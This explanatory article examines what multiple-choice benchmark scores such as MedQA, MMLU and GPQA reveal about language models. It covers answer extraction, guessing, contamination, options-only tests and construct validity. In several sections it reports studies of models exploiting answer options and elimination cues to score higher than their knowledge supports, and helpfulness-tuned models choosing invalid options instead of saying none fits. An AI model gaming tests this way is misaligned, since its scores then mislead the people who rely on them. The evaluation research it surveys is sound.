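# What multiple-choice benchmark scores show about the reliability of language models in use

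## What a multiple-choice score is and what it is used to claim

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. A language model is a program that takes in text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and produces text by choosing one token after another. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between models. In medicine, people can cite a high score on licensing-exam questions to argue that a model is ready for public use.

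People who put questions to a language model make typing errors, leave out important details, include irrelevant ones, and want advice more than the letter of an answer option, as in a multiple-choice exam. How much a score shows about a model in that setting depends partly on how the score was produced.

### One item, from prompt to score

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) assembled the MedQA benchmark from medical board exams. Their paper, *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, includes the following case. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He and his girlfriend use condoms, but he recently had unprotected sex with someone else on holiday. He has no rash or sores. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme those cells release, but a culture grows nothing. The options for the most likely cause are (A) Chlamydia trachomatis,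 (B) systemic lupus erythematosus, (C) Mycobacterium tuberculosis, and (D) Treponema pallidum, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The marked answer is A. A question with its options and marked answer is called an item, and the wrong options are called distractors.

A model receives a multiple-choice question as a block of text. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) set a common format for it. The prompt starts by saying that multiple-choice questions on a given subject follow, includes up to five solved examples, then presents the new question with its lettered options and ends with "Answer:". Other teams use a simpler prompt. The template in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) has only the question, the lettered options and "Answer:".

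A scoring program then obtains a letter from the model, compares it with the marked one, and records a one or a zero. It does this for all 1,273 items in MedQA's English test set and takes the average. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write the result as

Acc(f, s) = (1/N) Σ 1[ĉᵢ = aᵢ]

Here f is the model, N is the number of items, aᵢ is the answer marked correct for item i, and ĉᵢ is the answer that an extraction procedure s obtains from the model's output. The bracket equals one when the two answers match. Accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the extraction procedure, although published scores usually carry only the model's name.

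### Two ways of reading an answer

In the older procedure, the model writes nothing. The program compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D directly after "Answer:" and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way. A related method, cloze scoring, doesn't use letters. As *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes it, the program attaches each option to the question separately and compares the probabilities of the options' own words. Option order therefore has no effect. Longer options tend to score lower, because each further token multiplies in another number below one, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) reports scores normalised for length. The model also sees each option alone, so it cannot compare the options with one another. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a study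 of healthcare exam questions, offers this as one reason why its probability-based scores were notably lower than those from written answers.

The alternative is to let the model write a response and then extract the answer from the text. Only this method works with a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer, so it suits reasoning models, which are trained to produce one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, search the output for "answer is" followed by a letter, try a second pattern if that fails, and pick an option at random if both fail. With ten options, the random pick will be counted as correct for about ten of every hundred responses in which neither pattern finds an answer.

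A model's most probable first letter and its written answer can differ on a large share of items. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on MMLU for six chat models of the time. They differed on 9.0% of items for Mixtral 8x7b and on 51.4% for Llama2 7b. Chat models tend to open with "Sure" or a refusal, so the first-letter probabilities may describe a reply that the model would not have produced. Accuracy differed far less. For Mistral 7b v0.1, the written answers scored 52.0% and the first letters 51.2%, although the two disagreed on 15.1% of the items. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were more stable than the first letters when the prompt changed.

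Written answers are also hard to score automatically, and Molfese and colleagues measured the problem by comparing scoring methods with human readers. Four annotators read 1,000 outputs from eight small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and noted which option, if any, each output gave as its answer. In one example, a model is asked about the nature of a desert environment. It writes about low rainfall and concludes that the most probable answer "may be C", which is correct, and a human reader records C. The letter probabilities give A, and the pattern search finds no answer because the phrasing matches none of its patterns. When the prompt demands a fixed format, the model replies "Answer: D", and every method records D, which is wrong.

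Such cases are common enough to change a conclusion. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU items, pattern search failed to extract an answer from 8.2% of the responses in which models reasoned in writing. It put the models' average accuracy at 57.6% with written reasoning and 57.7% when they had to answer in a fixed format, which suggested that reasoning did not help. With xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, the averages were 60.3% with reasoning and 58.0% without.

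xFinder agreed with the human readers more often than pattern search did, and it has a blind spot. Asked where most Venus figurines come from, one model argued for Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The annotators labelled outputs of this kind as containing no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 more in which the reasoning and the last line conflict, and the larger version of xFinder flagged 1.9% of them. A model that contradicts itself can thus collect full marks whenever its last line happens to be right.

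The problem persists in newer models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching between letter probabilities and written answers changed the scores of eight models, by a median of 2.8 percentage points and a maximum of 40.9. One benchmark was set to stop generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6, a reasoning model, produced a line break before any answer, and fixing this setting, the length limit and the answer extraction together recovered 85.9 points. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar drop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. A model scored 0.08% when its responses were limited to eight tokens and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. Verma also scored one fixed set of outputs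 with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%.

The choice of scoring method usually makes a difference of a few points, but it occasionally makes the score invalid. When that happens, many responses tend to have hit the length limit or contained no answer the scoring program could read, so it is worth asking what share of responses had each problem. The scoring method can also affect comparisons between models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranks options by probability for open-weight models but reads written answers from closed models, whose probabilities are not accessible, so a gap between the two groups combines differences in ability and scoring method.

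### What guessing contributes

A model that picks blindly among four options gets 25% right, and among ten options 10%. The simplest correction for luck supposes that the model knows the answer to a share p of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. With k options its expected accuracy is then

A = p + (1 − p)/k, which gives p = (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

A score of 90% with four options corresponds to a known share of 86.7%, and the other 3.3 points come from lucky guesses. With ten options, the known share is 88.9%. The correction is larger at lower scores. At 50%, the known share is 33% with four options and 44% with ten.

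In practice, guesses are rarely blind. In the MedQA case above, anyone who connects unprotected sex with infection can rule out lupus, and probably tuberculosis, and then has an even chance between the two remaining options. Such partial knowledge earns credit that the formula counts as full knowledge, and so can cues in the wording of the options. Offering ten options reduces this benefit only if the extra wrong answers are plausible.

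### Five benchmarks and where their ceilings lie

Hendrycks and colleagues' benchmark, MMLU, covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its questions from free online sources, including practice questions for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. To make a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues removed the MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly, added problems from science websites and college exams, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write more wrong answer options. Domain experts wrote GPQA's biology, physics and chemistry questions to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA's Diamond subset as the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

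ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), contains science questions from school tests for roughly ages 8 to 13. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) built ARC's Challenge Set from the questions that two simple programs got wrong, one using text search and the other word association. The English part of MedQA comes from real and mock versions of the US medical licensing exam. Its builders randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four options.

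| Benchmark | Items | Options | Early model score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 | 4 | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 89.8% (estimate for experts) |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10, mean 9.47 | 72.6% (GPT-4o, 2024) | – |
| GPQA | 448, of which 198 Diamond | 4 | 39% (GPT-4 at release, Diamond) | 65% experts, 34% skilled non-experts (full set) |
| ARC | 7,787, of which 2,590 Challenge | 3 to 5 | about chance (2018, Challenge) | – |
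| MedQA, English | 12,723, of which 1,273 test | 4 | 36.7% (2020) | about 87% (95th percentile of US exam takers) |

The model scores in the table are out of date, and they show how quickly such tests stop being useful for comparing strong models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. More than a year later, GPT-4o scored 87.4%, within three points of the estimate for experts. Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro because MMLU no longer separated strong models. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about one point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro, but the newer test's advantage did not last either. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking whose six tests included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, closed to submissions in March 2025 because its creators judged it obsolete as models improved at reasoning and at acting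 as agents.

A benchmark's ceiling is also somewhat below 100%, because some of its marked answers are wrong. Expert reviewers for MMLU-Pro found 350 incorrect answers and 385 unusable questions among the items that came from MMLU. Near the ceiling, a lead of a point or two may be due to these errors or to chance. If we treat the items as a random sample of possible questions, a score of 90% on MedQA's test set has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The margin for the same score on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 items, is about 4 points.

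### Why researchers keep using the format

Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to grade and has no standard metric. It is still hard to grade. A written answer to the MedQA case might name chlamydia, add two less likely causes and recommend a test, and two physicians could disagree about how much credit it deserves. A computer can grade a choice among four options at almost no cost, so a benchmark can include thousands of questions across dozens of subjects. That many questions give smaller margins of error than a panel of human graders could easily match. Because everyone answers the same questions, a laboratory can compare this year's model with last year's, and either with people who took the exam.

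A low multiple-choice score is also more informative than a high one. If a model cannot pick the right organism out of four when the case description gives every finding, there is little reason to expect good advice from it when the same illness is described more vaguely. A low score is therefore a sound reason to reject a model for medical work, once someone has ruled out failures of the kind Verma describes. A high score removes that reason but does not show that the model is fit for the work.

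### Accuracy, robustness, consistency and calibration

Accuracy describes one run with one fixed wording and format. Robustness concerns how performance changes under a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same, such as a typo, a rewording or a new option order. Each resulting version of an item is a variant. Wang and colleagues ran models under 24 prompt styles, and scores varied by 4 to 5% on MMLU and by about 2% on MMLU-Pro. By that measure, the models look fairly robust.

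A model is consistent on an item if it gives the same answer to every variant of that item. Its total score can stay the same across variants even when its answers to individual items change. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 items correctly in the original wording and 90 again after a rewording. One misses the same ten items both times. The other misses ten different items the second time, so it answers only 80 correctly in both wordings. If a model has 90% accuracy on each of m variants, the share of items it gets right in every variant can be anywhere from 100 − 10m percent to 90%, so with five variants it can be as low as 50%. A consistent model can also be inaccurate, since it can repeat the same mistake in every wording.

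Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. An accuracy score contains no information about confidence, so two models can both have 90% accuracy when one has low confidence in most of its errors and the other has 99% confidence in every answer. The first is a much safer source for someone deciding when to consult a doctor. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the average confidence of GPT-3, a model from 2020, could differ from its accuracy in a subject by up to 24 percentage points.

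### From 90% on MedQA to safe advice for patients

The claim that a model can safely advise patients because it scores 90% on MedQA rests on four inferences.

The score has to reflect medical knowledge. It might instead reflect contamination, the presence of test items in the model's training data, which is a real possibility for questions that were freely available online before MedQA existed. The answer options might also raise the score, since models sometimes beat chance without seeing the question. Supporting this step requires a search for leaked items, new questions that cannot have been in any model's training data, and a free-answer test, in which the model must produce "chlamydia" without seeing it in a list of options.

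The model's knowledge must also produce stable answers. If the model answers chlamydia for the case as printed but syphilis when "urination" is misspelled, it has the knowledge in some sense, but that is of little use to the patient. Testing for stability requires variants of each item and a count of the items on which the answer changes. A second average is not enough, as the two imaginary models showed.

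The step from stable answers to free-form use is much larger. The exam case gives almost everything the diagnosis requires, including the age, the sexual history, the examination and three laboratory results. A real patient may write that it burns when he pees and leave out the holiday. The model must then ask for more information and identify when the description has too little detail to support any answer. Multiple-choice items of this kind don't reward follow-up questions. Evidence for this step comes from conversations that start with what patients write, in which clinicians judge the model's questions and advice as well as its diagnosis.

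Finally, good advice has to lead to good outcomes. People may misread a reply, ignore it, or trust it when they shouldn't. Only a study that compares people who use the system with people who rely on whatever they would otherwise have used can show whether the system leads to good outcomes. An Oxford trial with members of the public took this approach. For a medical product, the outcome that matters is what people do next, for example whether those who need urgent care seek it.

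Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for a gap in the evidence for another. A rise from 90% to 95% on MedQA mainly strengthens the first inference and adds little support for the others.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because nobody can observe intelligence or extraversion directly. They call the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure its construct validity. One part of this is content validity, which requires that the items cover all the important aspects of the ability. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues found that more than 95% of the questions in four of the eight benchmarks tested recall of knowledge, so those scores measure little of the analysis that security work also demands. Another part is ecological validity, which is how closely the test resembles real settings. Deployment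 decisions depend most on predictive validity, the degree to which scores forecast later performance. Data on how high and low scorers later practise could in principle establish the predictive validity of a licensing exam for doctors. Those data would not carry over to a language model, because the exam is designed for candidates who can already talk to a patient and have spent years on hospital wards.

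In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how published benchmarks handle these issues. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models. Screening with GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 and coded each for what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its claims.

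Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they wanted to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their test with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most published rankings can't tell which gaps are larger than chance would produce. These percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and on the 46 that two people coded independently, agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect). The sample excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

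The reviewers turned their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. It works as well for people who have to interpret a score, and for 90% on MedQA its eight headings come to this:

1. Define the phenomenon. Jin and colleagues describe the exams as testing professional knowledge and the ability to make clinical decisions, and a single percentage does not separate the two.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. Answer format and extraction should neither cost the model points nor earn it any.
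3. Use a representative set of tasks. MedQA represents what exam boards ask, which differs from what patients ask. The checklist also calls for variations to which language models are known to be sensitive.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused material. Exam writers had human candidates in mind and had no reason to pose the same question in five wordings.
5. Prepare for contamination, with tests for leaked items and a set of questions held back from publication.
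6. Use statistics to compare models, starting with the sample size and a margin of error.
7. Analyse the errors. At 90% there are about 127 wrong answers in the test set, and it matters a good deal whether they concern rare syndromes or common emergencies.
8. Justify the validity of the test for the use in view, with its limitations.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K and consider the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, but they ask for more clarity when people use the result to make claims about logical reasoning in general. By the same standard, MedQA would count as a measure of performance on licensing-exam questions, but claims about how a model performs with patients would need separate evidence.

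### An attempt to put a number on validity

Kearns, one of the reviewers on that project, tried to test construct validity statistically, again using reasoning from psychology. If two tests both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity), and the two tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a history quiz (discriminant validity). If every test correlates strongly with every other, there is little reason to think any of them measures something specific.

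Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from formal logic to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part that model size could explain. A standard factor analysis, a method for explaining many scores by a few hidden abilities, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and rose with model size. Berriche and colleagues found the same pattern in cybersecurity, where a single dimension accounted for 95.25% of the variation across 23 tasks and ten models. On this evidence, a subject-specific score largely reflects how capable, or how large, a model is overall.

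Kearns's remedy, the "structured capabilities" model, lets a language model's size influence its hidden abilities, relates those abilities to scores through an S-shaped curve with a floor at the guessing rate, and allows for errors specific to each subtask. It splits the dominant factor into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns takes this as a sign that the general factor was a stand-in for size. But in the thesis's own comparison, a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size found almost the same three factors, which weakens that interpretation because the curve seems to account for most of the split.

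Kearns also tested the model's predictions by withholding one subtask at a time, fitting each method to the other 18 and to the lower-scoring 80% of results on the withheld one, and predicting the top 20%. The new model had a lower average squared error than the best existing method (1.156 against 1.473) and did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.637). Predictions from size alone were far worse, with an error of 3.561. Scores on some multiple-choice tasks therefore help predict scores on others. To establish predictive validity for medical advice, researchers would need a record, for many models, of what happened to the people who used them, and would have to test whether scores predict those outcomes.

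## Finding out what the answer options give away

The options for the MedQA case about the man with painful urination are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. Two of these are sexually transmitted infections, so even someone who never reads the case can guess that the answer is probably one of those two. A patient who describes the same symptoms to a chatbot gives it no such list. A buyer can check how much of a score depends on the options by inspecting the items, then testing the model without the questions, and then without the options.

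### Auditing the items

Educators have long used written rules to catch bad multiple-choice questions, but the builders of AI benchmarks have rarely adopted them. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control. Their BenchMarker program uses language models to look for contamination, shortcuts and writing errors.

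The program checks for contamination by searching the web for a question together with its marked answer, and a model judges whether the item appears there word for word or nearly so. It checks for shortcuts by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet try to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It reports a shortcut if they find the right answer but guess a different question. It checks for writing errors by having a model compare each item with 19 rules from education research, which require, for example, a clear question, plausible distractors and only one correct option.

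The team ran the program on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. The program found on the web 47% of the items from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Every item it checked from HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, broke at least two writing rules. Items from student exams had far fewer writing errors than items written by crowdworkers or generated by programs, but they were online more often, many as study aids.

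About 45% of the MMLU items were online, and ten models averaged 85% on those and 75% on the rest. Memorisation could explain the difference, but widely copied questions may also be easier. Across all 12 benchmarks the averages were much closer, at 78% and 76%. Writing errors had a larger effect and lowered scores. Models averaged 75% on items with two or more errors and 84% on the others. Without the flawed items, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random moved no model by more than one place.

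Attempts to improve a benchmark can add new flaws. BenchMarker's estimates suggest that the distractors GPT-4-Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro made two flaws more common than in MMLU. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change". Both are correct, so getting the physics right isn't enough to pick the marked answer.

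BenchMarker's percentages are predictions by language models. The best models agreed with human annotators about 71% of the time on contamination and 82% on shortcuts and writing errors. That is reliable enough for comparing benchmarks or choosing items to reread, but not for deleting items automatically. When three models rewrote TruthfulQA items to remove the reported errors, about two thirds of the items still had two or more errors, and over half had a new one. If a model scores 90% on MedQA, a clinician could instead read the 127 or so items it got wrong, since some of them may have a second defensible answer.

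### Testing without the question

An options-only test gives the model the answer options without the question. If the items work as intended, the model should do no better than chance. The idea comes from earlier work on language datasets, where researchers trained classifiers on incomplete inputs to see whether the missing part mattered. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, adapted it for large language models that need only a few solved examples in the prompt.

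"Artifacts or Abduction: How Do LLMs Answer Multiple-Choice Questions Without the Question?" tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, showing them only the answer options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where random guessing would score about 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model may be able to pick out the correct ending by its style alone.

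To find the cause, Balepur and colleagues first tested for memorisation by showing the models the question with four identical options, all correct, or with four blank ones. Only a model that remembered the answer letter could do well, and none did much better than the baseline. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they saw the options together, so they seem to use relations between options, such as one even number among three odd ones. Llama could also sometimes work out the question from the options. In 43 ARC cases it chose the right answer and produced a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original.

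### Memorised items or clues in the options

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, came to a different conclusion about memorisation. They gave 17 open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, only the answer options from six benchmarks, including two in Chinese. They left out chat models because these may refuse to answer when there is no question. Most of the models scored well above chance. Qwen2-72B got 48.8% on MMLU, and InternLM-2.5-7B got 74.9% on HellaSwag, compared with 89.2% with the questions included.

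Shuffling the options made almost no difference (the average on ARC went from 38.37% to 38.19%), so a preference for certain positions can't explain the scores. Cao and colleagues then kept each correct answer but replaced its distractors with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell to 35.3%, which they took as a sign that models had memorised particular sets of options. But replacing the distractors also breaks up the relations between options that a model could use to infer the question, so the result is consistent with either memorisation or inference.

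Their experiment with deliberate contamination is stronger evidence. They trained Llama 2 7B on the test items of 15 MMLU subjects and left out 15 others. Options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in the trained subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% in the others. Exposure to test items can produce very high options-only scores, but the experiment does not establish that exposure produced the scores of the released models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

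The rise of almost nine points in the untrained subjects also suggests that the model learned clues that carry over to new items. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured such learning directly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items left out of the training. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Before the training, it had scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so about 18 points came from patterns shared between items.

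A high options-only score is therefore a reason to suspect contamination but cannot confirm it. Cao and colleagues propose a detection method that shuffles an item's options four times and marks the item as contaminated if the model picks the right answer at least twice without the question. They tested it on 5,000 items that they had trained a model on and 5,000 that they had not. The method marked 84.7% of the trained items, and 76.4% of the items it marked were trained ones. Those figures imply that it also marked about 26% of the clean items, which is how often a blind guesser would be right at least twice in four attempts. The trained items came from HellaSwag and the clean ones from MMLU, so differences between the benchmarks may also have affected the result.

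Cao and colleagues also used the method to remove items that models could answer without the question. On the remaining MMLU items, Qwen2-72B's accuracy fell by 12.5 points to 70.2%. Some drop was inevitable because the method removes items that models tend to get right. The larger models still did best on the remaining items, so their lead did not come from the removed ones.

### Testing without the options

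The options may also help a model that can see the question. Researchers measure this by comparing the model's multiple-choice score with its score on a free-answer test. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) makes this comparison for 27 models and 15 benchmarks, using five formats.

| What the model sees | What it does | What the result helps to show |
|---|---|---|
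| Options only | Reasons, then chooses | Clues in the options |
| Question and options | Reasons, then chooses | The usual benchmark score |
| Question only | Reasons, then writes an answer | Performance without a list |
| Question first, options after the reasoning | Reasons, then gives a letter at once | Whether the reasoning led to an answer on the list |
| Options that include "none of the above" | Reasons, then chooses | Reliance on elimination |

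The researchers removed questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those containing "which of the following", and questions whose answers their grading program could not process. They usually tested open models on up to 5,000 questions per benchmark, and tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o on up to 1,000. For benchmarks originally without options, such as GSM8K, they mostly used existing multiple-choice versions whose wrong options came from other models' mistakes.

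All models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had no options. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, nearly all of which scored above 90% with options. But o3, whose size OpenAI has not published, scored 77.3% without options, so its gain was at most 22.7 points. As models get better at answering without options, they have less room to gain from seeing them, so a current model needs its own test.

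The version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers the same numbers of models and benchmarks. It also reports a new finding, that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about its actual mistake. This matters for error analysis because a model that picks syphilis in the MedQA case may have confused two infections, or it may have reached a diagnosis that was not listed and chosen the nearest option. Its free answer would help to distinguish these explanations.

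Reasoning models may make such good use of options partly because of how they are trained. Developers often reward them for correct final answers, and multiple-choice questions are convenient for this because a program can check the answers. Guo, Ge and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that training on these questions can reward guessing and simple elimination.

### Correcting the gap for guesses

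Part of any gap comes from lucky guesses. Raman and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k

A_MC is the accuracy with the question and options together, A_FT is the accuracy on the free-answer test, and k is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 70% without them. Then

E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.525 = 0.125.

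A model that can answer 70% of the items unaided and guesses blindly on the other 30% would get a quarter of those right, for an expected score of 77.5%. The actual score is 90%, so blind guessing would explain 7.5 points of the 20-point gap but not the other 12.5. With ten options and the same two scores, E would be 0.17, because blind guesses succeed less often.

Answer options can help a model in several ways, so Raman and colleagues interpret a positive E too narrowly when they attribute it to reliance on the options instead of underlying knowledge. A model may rule out three options, work backwards from each to see which fits, or notice that its calculation matches none of them and find the mistake. Options can also show what kind of answer is expected, such as a species of bacterium rather than "an infection". E also rises if the free-answer grader rejects good answers, even when the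 options didn't help the model.

They also tried to separate clues in the options from the benefit of seeing the question and options together. They subtracted the options-only score from the usual one and compared the result with how models scored when they reasoned before seeing the options. All but one of the models they could test this way still gained from seeing the options while reasoning.

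### "None of the above" as a test of elimination

If a model finds answers by elimination, it should do worse when the right answer is removed from the list. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in every item with a statement that no other option is correct. In one item out of k, the statement replaced the correct answer and so became correct itself. In the others it replaced a distractor, so a model could not do well by always choosing it.

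In the MedQA case, the options might then be "no other option is correct," lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. A model that has diagnosed chlamydia from the findings should choose the first option, while one that looks for the most plausible disease listed will probably choose syphilis.

Reasoning models first worked on the question alone, then saw the altered list of options and could reason again. Most scored 2 to 15 points lower than in the usual format. DeepSeek R1 70B avoided the "none" option in 94% of the items where "none" was wrong. Where "none" was right, the model chose it in only 58% of items and picked a wrong answer in the other 42%. Some of those errors will be due to the model not knowing the answer, so its free-response answers to the same items are needed for comparison.

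In options-only tests, the replacement also led models to choose "none of the above" too often. Reasoning models chose it 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%, although it was right in only 25% of items. In their written reasoning, models often treated the task as a trick question. Reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3 with the replacement, which suggests that much of their advantage depended on the correct answer being in the list.

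Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models questions with no valid answer option, including medical questions. Models with additional training to be helpful often picked an invalid option, while models without that training were better at refusing. This weakness could matter in a clinic, where a doctor who asks a model to choose between three suspected diagnoses needs to know when the findings fit none of them.

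### Harder and more numerous distractors

Raman and colleagues tested whether MMLU-Pro's longer lists of options give less away than MMLU's. They applied the simple correction for luck to the options-only scores, so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. Nearly all models without reasoning training scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though still above chance. Two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU.

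Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier gave the opposite result. On the same scale, its 39% on MMLU becomes 0.19 and its 41% on MMLU-Pro becomes 0.34. Training probably explains the difference. A model trained on thousands of MMLU-Pro option lists can learn how GPT-4-Turbo's distractors differ from the original options, while a model that sees the lists for the first time has to rely on general knowledge. Adding distractors lowers the expected score from blind guessing, but it can also add clues if the new distractors come from a different writer.

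### How much strict grading adds to the gap

Raman and colleagues graded free answers with a fixed program rather than a language model. For numbers, the program rounds the reference answer to the precision of the model's answer and requires an exact match. If the reference is 3.14 and the model writes 3.142, the answer counts as wrong, although the same model would choose 3.14 if it were given options. A program for comparing mathematical expressions checks other answers, but it cannot recognise synonyms.

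They did check for one form of this problem. When reasoning models got an item right with options but wrong without them, the correct option was closest to the model's free answer in about 23% of cases. That share would be about 8 points of a 35-point gap. It includes near misses as well as grading errors, and leaves out correct answers that the program could not read. The share was much larger for some other models, at 86% for Gemma 3 12B, so most of their gain may have come from picking the nearest number.

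Errors of this kind directly affect E. If the grader in the worked example had wrongly rejected answers to 10% of the items, the true free-answer accuracy would be 80%, and E would fall from 0.125 to 0.05. With four options, each percentage point of accuracy lost to bad grading adds 0.0075 to E.

The gap remains when grading allows for different wordings. Chandak and colleagues used language models to judge whether free answers matched the reference. On GPQA Diamond questions that people had judged answerable without options, accuracy was more than 20% lower than in the multiple-choice format, and the best models scored 60%. If a model fell from 80% to 60%, E would be 0.10. This suggests that part of the gap is real, but that 30 to 40 points is too high as a general estimate of what options contribute. The two studies used different models and questions, so one figure cannot be subtracted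 from the other.

### Whether using the options is a fault

Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice was still a good proxy for free-answer performance if models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. This helps anyone who wants to keep automatic grading, since the model can reason about the question alone and then match its answer to a letter.

The method has three weaknesses. Some models wrote the right answer and then chose the wrong letter, which happened 67.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-32B but less than 1% for Llama 3 8B. Reasoning models also tend to start reasoning again when they see the options, unless the tester can switch that off. Finally, the method predicts performance on free-answer versions of benchmark questions, which are still complete and carefully worded. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt about medical benchmarks,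 where near-human accuracy has led to claims of clinical readiness.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models with and without the questions on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. All the models scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the models could also see the question. Longer reasoning added little further improvement.

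The researchers then read 180 options-only chains of thought for ARC items. Some used shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, noticed what several options had in common or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model reconstructed the question, its version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right answer, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. In the BenchMarker audit, options-only accuracy on TruthfulQA was 83%, but only 6% of items counted as having shortcuts after the program excluded those where the models had inferred the question.

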